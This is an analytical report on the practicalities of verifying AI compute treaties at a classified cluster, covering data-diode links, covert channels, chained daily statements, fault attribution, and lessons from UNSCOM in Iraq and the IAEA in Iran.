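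A link that carries data all day is much harder to make uniform than one that sends a single packet a night. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* considers a device that collects outgoing packets and releases them in batches every 10 milliseconds. It calculates that variations in the traffic could still carry up to about 19 bits per batch, and that the order of the packets could carry more. At 19 bits per batch, a 32-byte key could be sent out in about a seventh of a second. The paper proposes fixing both the number of packets for each connection in each batch and the order of the connections.

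Someone watching the link can detect an outage even if the traffic is normally uniform. If a fire or an attack shuts down the cluster and the statement stops, the watcher knows by the next morning. Batteries and a separate room for the recorder would help with a power cut, but if the records were lost, the operator would have nothing truthful to send.

Training totals also reveal something about the pace of work, even when they are rounded and delayed. Outsiders may learn as much from the site's electricity use or how full its car park is, in which case keeping traffic on the link uniform removes only one of several clues.

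People are less regular than machines, and a watcher can learn from their delays. A clerk who carries out a sheet of paper every morning may be late on the day before an operation because everyone is busy. Couriers with discs can be delayed in the same way, though a monthly trip gives a watcher fewer chances to notice. An inspector learns the most, and if the operator asks to postpone a random visit, the inspector may suspect that something is going on.

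### Who supplies the link, and who repairs it?

A link can work as the operator ordered and still have hidden functions. Cankaya cites researchers who put a hidden flaw into a chip by changing how its silicon was treated, without adding circuits or changing the layout. Even an electron microscope would have trouble finding it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Even a perfect inspection on the first day would not rule out later tampering, because technicians return to make repairs.

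The best-known example comes from Iraq, where United Nations inspectors replaced removable media with a standing link. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and eliminate Iraq's forbidden weapons. Gellman (*Washington Post*, 2 March 1999) described how its remote monitoring system grew from 1993 to cover more than 300 sites. At first, equipment at each site recorded video and logs of electricity use on magnetic tape, and inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the camera images to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations, which let inspectors see distant sites almost immediately.

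According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who installed and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the stations to pick up Iraqi military communications, which travelled in narrow microwave beams that aircraft and satellites could not easily intercept. The chief designer and his team made repeated "maintenance" trips between September 1995 and June 1996. UNSCOM had not authorised the eavesdropping and got nothing from it. One inspector told Gellman that the commission had no interest in the rotation of Iraqi troops.

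The people involved disputed or avoided the story. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, said "I think it can't be true". He argued that the stations stood in the open and that Iraqi counterintelligence agents took them apart all the time and would have noticed anything that did not belong. His successor, Richard Butler, said through a spokesman that he knew nothing about it. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny the story. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* (1999), a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but he would not comment on whether it had kept the commission uninformed. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, said he had no direct knowledge of American spying.

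Gellman's account is not proof, because it rests on documents and anonymous government employees. But it is detailed, and the officials who could have denied it outright declined to. The best objection is Ekeus's, that the host's frequent inspections of the equipment would have exposed the antennas. Gellman's account implies that those inspections missed them.

The case is also relevant to Cankaya's argument that the fear of getting caught will deter a state. American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but went ahead because they thought the stakes were high and discovery was unlikely. This kind of deterrence works only if the other side believes in the inspections.

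Checking message contents would not have helped Iraq. The reported antennas at the relay stations picked up other signals, and did not tamper with the video or hide anything in it. The relevant defence is control over who builds and repairs the equipment.

In Cankaya's design, the operator supplies the forwarding unit that transmits to the outside, and the verifier can observe its output but not alter it. Iraq could similarly have asked to build the relays itself and let UNSCOM check the signal at each end. For repairs, the operator's staff could fit spare parts while the verifier watched, using a stock that both sides had sealed. The old parts would stay on site for examination.

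This arrangement moves the supply problem to equipment the operator controls, where the problem is smaller but remains. Cankaya treats a chip as untrustworthy unless the party relying on it made and assembled it at home, and few countries can make all the chips in even a simple forwarding unit. The others could choose old, slow parts from several suppliers, which would at least make it harder for one foreign agency to tamper with all of them.

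The verifier's recorder also has to be inside the building, and it might contain a radio. Cankaya would install radio and sound sensors that would alert the other side only if there were a violation. The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* does not cover such signals.

Removable media, such as tapes, would have avoided the need for relay stations with towers near military headquarters. They still depend on hardware that someone supplied, such as a disc drive or a printer, but that hardware stays inside the facility. Inspection teams can also be infiltrated. CBS News reported that Scott Ritter, a former inspector, claimed in a forthcoming book that the CIA had put paramilitary officers on UN teams and that nine CIA officials were on a team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996. The *New York Times*, which had seen proofs of the book, noted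 that he did not prove all his claims. Ekeus recalled stopping American team leaders from reporting directly to Washington in 1991.

A UN panel drew a similar conclusion soon after the reports. It advised UNSCOM to use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, 1999). The advice would suit an AI verifier's technicians at least as well as its inspectors, but a UN contract would not stop a government from recruiting an employee.

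### Will the verifier ask for more later?

Even if a link may have taken years to approve, an operator can add a field to its existing messages in an afternoon. Suppose the verifier of the hypothetical cluster starts with one training total a quarter. After a scandal at another site, it asks for monthly totals. A year later it wants them broken down by type of workload, and then by user. Because each request looks small beside the data already being sent, and refusing looks suspicious, the operator ends up sending information that it would have rejected at the start.

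A second eavesdropping operation in Iraq seems to have changed in this way. UNSCOM's leaders knew about this one, which used commercial scanners to listen to the radio signals that Iraqi officials used while hiding weapons from inspectors. Ekeus said the United Nations ran and controlled it. In a January 1999 press account republished by Global Policy Forum, Ritter agreed about the early years but said the United States took over in April 1998, with Butler's approval. He said that by July the system was largely automatic and the Americans could listen remotely.

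The purpose may have changed as well. Gellman (1999) wrote in an earlier *Washington Post* report that Annan had evidence, which he considered convincing, that the inspectors had helped collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government. The White House spokesman denied that anyone had used intelligence gathered in support of UNSCOM to bring about regime change. Another American official called the unrelated intelligence "a kind of windfall", because the people who hid the weapons were also in Saddam Hussein's inner circle.

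That last explanation may be the most worrying for an operator, because data that a verifier collects for one purpose can turn out to be useful for another even if nobody planned an abuse. The damage to the inspectors was serious either way. The Arms Control Association wrote at the time that the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility.

The operator can make expansion difficult by building the limits into the equipment. If the forwarding unit accepts only 112 bytes a day in a fixed layout, nobody can add a user's name just by changing the software. Someone would have to open a box that both parties had sealed and replace a circuit. At a classified site, a new field would also need a new release decision. The operator can unplug its forwarding unit at any time, although it would then have to explain why transmissions had stopped.

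Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. Their suggested safeguards include limiting verification to very large uses of computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The approval requirement matters if a link could ever carry commands into the facility, for example to disable chips. A strictly outbound link can't carry such commands, which is a good reason to keep it outbound.

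Hardware limits do not determine what the verifier may ask about the records that stay inside. Cankaya wants verifiers to be able to re-examine old evidence with newer software, because a cheater cannot predict what future software will detect. This strengthens verification, but an operator who agrees to a set of questions in 2027 may face quite different ones in 2035, even though the 112 bytes stay the same.

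The two sides could agree that no new program may examine the records until both have signed it, and that the operator may destroy records after a set number of years. Both rules make a clever cheater somewhat less likely to be caught. An operator of a classified cluster should probably still insist on them, because its commitment would otherwise be open-ended.

The same pressure applies to other methods. A verifier can ask for a second disc as easily as for another field, but staff have to approve each disc and may object. A reviewer will also notice a new line on a printed page. Inspectors are harder to limit because they inevitably see things outside their remit. The UN panel on Iraq thought it necessary to say that monitoring should serve only to carry out Security Council resolutions.

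### Will other people want links too?

A ban on outgoing connections is easy to enforce because any outgoing cable a guard finds is a violation. Once one connection is permitted, the guard has to know which cable is allowed. The exception also gives others a precedent for requesting their own. The chip supplier may want failure reports, the cooling contractor may want temperatures, and the electricity company may want data to forecast demand. Each can offer to use a data diode and point out that the verifier already has one.

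The risks add up even if each link is reasonably safe. Suppose each link has a 1% chance per year of a serious mistake, such as a technician connecting the wrong cable. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 10% with one link and about 40% with five.

The reply is that isolated sites already make exceptions. They let in software updates, and many classified networks have approved gateways to less classified ones. If the hypothetical cluster can send its statement through an existing gateway, it adds no new exit. If it needs a new link, the written exception can set conditions that few other requests would meet, such as a legal duty to report, a message of no more than 112 bytes, and contents that the operator can recompute in full. A cooling contractor's request to send out temperature readings, for example, would fail at least two of these conditions.

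Written conditions work only as long as officials apply them. A commander who wants to please an important supplier can find a reason for another exception. No public data show how often this happens on classified networks.

Governments may have a similar worry about each other, that accepting a link at one site could make it harder to refuse one at the next. Nuclear safeguards offer weak evidence of this. Between 2022 and 2024, the IAEA's remote data streams multiplied in countries that already had them, while the number of participating countries stayed the same. But the extra streams may simply reflect new equipment that those countries welcomed.

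Smartt does not tie states' hesitancy about remote transmission to particular fears. Earlier papers are a little more specific. *Remote monitoring for international safeguards*, a 1997 paper from Sandia and a contractor, called sending data out of a facility or across a border one of the most important potential constraints. It concluded that states could seriously consider cross-border monitoring only under comprehensive, transparent and open arrangements. *Remote monitoring in international safeguards*, published slightly earlier, said the arrangements also had to be cooperative and "nonadversarial". Both papers give engineers' views of what would make states agree, not any government's own reasons for refusing.

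The last condition is a problem for AI agreements between rivals. Cankaya assumes the opposite, that the two sides are hostile states with the best cyber weapons in the world, and tries to make the link safe anyway. His technical defences may well be good enough for a 112-byte statement. But a government might still refuse because it does not want a rival's equipment in its building or does not want to be the first to accept it.

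Supporters of remote monitoring have usually responded to such reluctance by citing benefits to the host. Nilsen expected fewer intrusive inspections and lower costs for hosting foreign inspectors. He also argued that a link could improve physical security. Opening a store of nuclear material means removing locks, doors and concrete blocks, so the store is arguably safest when nobody visits. The same argument applies to a classified cluster, where each inspection brings strangers and electronics into the building. However, the IAEA's inspection figures do not show that remote links reduced visits, so a state that accepts a link in exchange for fewer inspections should get the number of inspections in writing.

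The alternatives to the link also set precedents. A site that bans removable media has to make an exception for compliance discs, and other departments may ask for the same treatment. Admitting foreign inspectors to a classified site is probably a bigger concession than the link or the discs, and other treaty bodies would notice it. Taking out a sheet of paper sets the least troublesome precedent, because staff at most classified sites can already remove a page that a reviewer has approved.

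## What happens when a record is missing, late or does not match?

Some records will fail to arrive whichever route an operator chooses, because fibres come loose, couriers fall ill, typists skip lines and disks wear out. The verifier has to notice each failure and decide whether it was an accident or an attempt to hide something.

### How a verifier notices a gap

Suppose the hypothetical cluster numbers its daily statements starting on 1 January 2027, so statement 200 covers 19 July. A verifier that holds 199 and 201 but not 200 knows that 200 is missing. The same check works for statements sent over a data diode, on paper or on disc, although a verifier that receives one disc a month may learn of the gap weeks late.

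Even with a counter, the operator could hold back statement 200 for a week, replace that day's unfavorable records, build a new Merkle tree and then send the statement. To prevent this, each statement can depend on the digest of the one before it.

Chaining the statements this way need not make them longer than 112 bytes. Before signing statement 201, the operator's software attaches the digest of statement 200. It signs the two together, then sends everything except that digest. The verifier attaches the digest of its own copy of statement 200 before checking the signature. If the two sides have different versions of statement 200, the check fails.

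If statement 200 is lost, the verifier cannot check 201 immediately. But the signature on 202 also covers 201, so the verifier can confirm 201 a day later. When the operator resends 200, only the version it used when signing 201 will match that signature. The records for 19 July are therefore fixed once 201 arrives, even if 200 has not.

A week-long outage is worse than seven separate one-day gaps because the operator can rewrite the whole week's records until a statement gets through. Reading out the root by phone each day would limit this. Cankaya suggests a related protection in which his network taps could sign the roots of a "Merkle mountain range", a form of Merkle tree that grows as new entries arrive.

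The operator should also send a statement every night, even if the cluster did nothing. Otherwise, the verifier could not tell an idle day from one whose activity was hidden. Idle chips still write records, but chips without power cannot, so the log server would add "no power" entries for them. The verifier can compare those entries with readings from the site's power meter.

Counters and chains show that records are missing but cannot recover them. A recorder on site can store a backup copy in a cabinet sealed by both parties. A year of records and salts takes up about 114 GB, so a 1 TB drive would hold more than eight years' worth.

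### Three failures at the hypothetical cluster

| Failure | What the verifier sees | What it can tell at once |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped day | Statement 199 for 18 July, then 201 for 20 July | Statement 200 is lost or withheld, and the signature on 201 has to wait |
| Replayed statement | Statement 199 again, on the night 200 is due | The signature is genuine, but the counter and date are old |
| Failed challenge | The record for one chip from 14:10 to 14:20 on 19 July does not lead to the root in statement 200 | The record has changed since the operator hashed it, or the operator has produced the wrong one |

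An intruder who controls the receiving computer might replay an old statement to disguise an outage, but the counter would expose the replay. The operator could instead put the old root into a new statement numbered 200 and sign it. However, every record contains its own time interval and a fresh salt, so two days of genuine records should never produce the same root. These checks would not detect a complete set of invented records for 19 July.

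The pattern of failed challenges can help identify the cause. If the operator has kept the tree's digests as well as the records, a single damaged record causes only its own challenge to fail. A bad 4,096-byte disk block damages about 20 consecutive records. If the operator has replaced all of a day's records, every challenge for that day fails. The verifier should therefore follow one failed challenge with several hundred more for the same day.

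A record can also match the root but conflict with a power reading or a rerun of the computation. In that case, the storage worked, and either the record was false when the chip wrote it or the other evidence is wrong.

### Fault, mistake or concealment?

Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A failed check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or checking software that mishandled an unusual case. If the verifier readily excuses faults, an operator can pass off cheating as a fault. If the verifier treats every bug as a deliberate violation, Cankaya expects false alarms to destroy the agreement quickly. He cites the overconfident intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

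There could be many false alarms. If a verifier monitors 100 honest sites and each has four faults a year, it will see 400 alarms a year. A site that disguises its cheating as a single fault will add only one more.

Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn its typical false alarms, and agreeing on a procedure of increasing disclosure that reliably ends by attributing the problem to error or malice. He does not cover the details of the investigation, partly because they are political. The testing is clearly worthwhile, but the procedure probably can't always reach a definite attribution, since a burnt-out disk may leave no evidence of why it failed. It would be more practical to base the consequences on how much computation remains unexplained.

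A lost statement matters little if the records survive. Scattered lost records are also fairly harmless, because a training run at the draft treaty's limit would fill 1.68 million records. If the parties tolerate the loss of 0.01% of records, or 144 a day, the gaps cover 24 chip-hours a day, or 8,760 a year, which is about 3% of such a run. But losing every record for one day leaves 240,000 chip-hours unexplained, enough for 86% of the run, and losing two days leaves more than enough for all of it. The parties should therefore be much stricter about missing days than about scattered missing records.

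The parties can also set a yearly limit on faults. If faults are independent and average four a year, an honest site will have 12 or more in a year only about once every 1,100 years. Among 100 honest sites, this would happen about once every 11 years, so the twelfth fault in a year could reasonably trigger a full investigation. Faults are not always independent, and one failing power supply might cause a dozen in a week. The parties could count those as one fault if the operator can prove the common cause.

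### Deadlines for resolving a gap

A verifier and an operator could agree on a schedule like this one, which starts when a statement is due.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | The operator resends the statement or reads it out by phone |
| 3 days | Staff open the sealed cabinet, recompute the root from the second copy and send the result |
| 14 days | An inspector examines the records, seals and equipment on site |
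| 30 days | The verifier declares the period unverified |

After a failed challenge, the operator would have 24 hours to find the right record in its backups before moving on to the sealed copy. This second step does not have to wait for an inspector if the cabinet has electronic seals, which log every opening. If the sealed copy fits the chain of statements, the verifier can record a fault and close the case. If it differs from the operator's own copy, the inspector should come immediately.

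Inspectors can find evidence that isn't in any file, such as a broken seal or a repair missing from the maintenance log. The operator should keep any failed part for them to examine, because throwing it away would destroy the best evidence that the fault was genuine.

Explaining a missing, late or mismatched record can reveal secrets. The operator of a classified facility may not want to say that a server failed because staff had moved its cooling equipment to another project. The parties could agree on a few codes for causes, such as power, storage, link, staff error and unknown, and have officials approve them for release in advance.

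The final deadline has a precedent in nuclear safeguards. If a state diverts a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount needed for a bomb, the IAEA aims to detect it within one month. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency cited this goal in July 2025 when it told Iran that verification of its stockpile was overdue. A published deadline lets a verifier say that a check is overdue without accusing anyone of cheating. At the cluster, a month is reasonable for closing a case but far too slow to stop a banned training run.

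When the verifier declares a period unverified, it adds the cluster's capacity for that period to the total of unexplained chip-hours, then subtracts whatever other evidence can rule out. If the power meter shows that the chips were nearly idle on 19 July, the verifier can subtract most of the 240,000 chip-hours. The declaration is not a finding of guilt, and the verifier can reverse it if the records turn up later and fit the chain.

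### How a deliberate failure can leak a secret

Suppose the verifier's sealed recorder builds the daily statement, and the recorder's maker has secretly programmed it to produce a wrong statement when it detects preparations for a military operation. The operator's forwarding unit detects the mismatch and correctly sends nothing. But the verifier was expecting a statement, so it learns from the absence that an operation is coming. The operator therefore cannot stop this signal by blocking wrong statements.

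Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on faults and counts each fault as one bit, which is right for a single yes-or-no question. Over a year, however, the device can also convey information through which nights it fails.

With no limit on faults, each night can carry one bit by having a fault or not, so a year can carry 365 bits, more than enough for a 32-byte (256-bit) encryption key. A limit of four faults a year leaves about 735 million possible patterns, or about 29 bits, so sending the key would take almost nine years. A limit of 11 faults would allow about 68 bits a year and cut the time to less than four years. The limit on the verifier's equipment should therefore be stricter than the limit on the operator's.

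After any fault, the operator could also replace the recorder with a sealed spare and examine the old one together with the verifier. This would make signalling through faults risky as well as slow, but it could not prevent the first bit from leaking. An operator that considers even one bit too dangerous would have to build the statement with its own equipment, and the verifier would lose the assurance that its recorder provides.

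### How Iran kept the IAEA's recordings

A second copy on site is useful only if the operator eventually lets the verifier read it. In Iran, the IAEA left its equipment running but never received the recordings it needed.

Under a 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored activities that ordinary safeguards did not fully cover, including the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran abandoned its commitments in stages and stopped carrying them out altogether on 23 February 2021. Twelve days earlier, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had warned Iran that the agency might not be able to recover the knowledge it would need to resume this monitoring later, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021).

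On 21 February the IAEA and Iran reached a temporary understanding. The agency would continue its "necessary verification and monitoring activities" for up to three months, and Iran would still comply fully with its ordinary safeguards agreement. The Arms Control Association noted that the details were in an unpublished annex. According to the Bangkok Post's *IAEA chides Iran for seriously undermining monitoring*, Iran promised to keep the recordings, intending to hand them over eventually.

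In May they extended the arrangement to 24 June. The IAEA (2021) said the extension was meant to let it re-establish continuity of knowledge. On 17 June Grossi wrote to ask what would happen to the data after the 24th, but the agreement expired without a replacement. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) quotes his complaint that inspectors could no longer service the equipment or replace its storage media.

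A new agreement on 12 September let inspectors do both, but the media would stay in Iran, sealed by the agency and Iran's atomic energy organisation. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Avoids IAEA Censure* reports that the agency could read the data only if the parties restored the 2015 deal, which they never did.

Inspectors serviced the equipment on 20–22 September everywhere except at a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj. Apparent sabotage there in June had destroyed one of the agency's four cameras, and Iran had not returned its storage medium, Euronews (2021) reported. An Iranian official said the September agreement did not cover the workshop because it was still under security and judicial investigation. Outsiders faced the attribution problem, since they could not tell whether the attack had destroyed the recording, investigators were holding it or Iran was hiding it. The workshop's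 other cameras did not help because the agency could not collect their recordings either.

In June 2022, Iran removed all the monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that the agency lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, key centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and cannot restore this knowledge.

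The IAEA reinstalled some equipment in May 2023, including cameras at workshops in Isfahan and enrichment monitors at Natanz and Fordow. But the new cameras could not show how many centrifuges Iran had made while no cameras were in place. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) still reports that the agency has had no access to the centrifuge workshops since February 2021.

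### What the agency can no longer establish

Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined the attacks. The IAEA had stopped inspections and withdrawn its inspectors by the end of the month, and Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July. The agency then lost continuity of knowledge about the nuclear material, including an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade.

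Inspections resumed at some undamaged sites that autumn under an agreement signed in Cairo. Iran ended the agreement in November, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. By June, the agency could not verify the size of Iran's uranium stockpile, how many centrifuges it had, or whether it had stopped enrichment.

The IAEA's latest report, from 13 November 2026, describes little progress. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency has still not inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025.

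In The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, Grossi writes that the agency cannot conclude "that there has been no diversion" of declared nuclear material. This is like the "unverified" status in the cluster's procedure, because the agency does not claim to have shown that Iran diverted anything.

Iran says that discussions on monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), but it has promised to resume full safeguards when conditions allow. Grossi had told Iran in February that it could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats. Iran's fear is understandable after two rounds of strikes, but accepting it as grounds for suspension would let a state stop verification when other governments most want it.

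### Was local storage to blame?

The gap between February 2021 and June 2022 was mainly due to the storage arrangement. The equipment was running for much of that time, but the recordings stayed in Iran. If the agency had received copies every night, it could have kept about 15 months of evidence about centrifuge production, apart from any lost to failures such as the one at Karaj. The arrangement also meant that the agency needed Iran's permission to replace storage media.

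Nightly copies would not have prevented the later losses. After Iran removed the equipment in June 2022, nothing was left to record or send data, and the IAEA links the permanent loss of knowledge to that decision. Inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants, so the agency could still account for nuclear material there until June 2025. It then lost track of the material because of the attacks and Iran's suspension of cooperation.

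Local storage may still have been the best arrangement available in 2021. Iran might well have refused to transmit the data, and without the compromise the cameras might have stopped in February. Keeping the recordings gave the agency a chance to fill the gap if diplomacy succeeded. The arrangement's serious weakness was that the recordings' release depended on a separate political deal.

An agreement for the hypothetical cluster should instead set fixed dates for opening the sealed copy, regardless of progress on other issues such as sanctions or trade. Even with daily digests, the operator could refuse to open the cabinet. The verifier would then have the quarterly totals already released but no way to check them.
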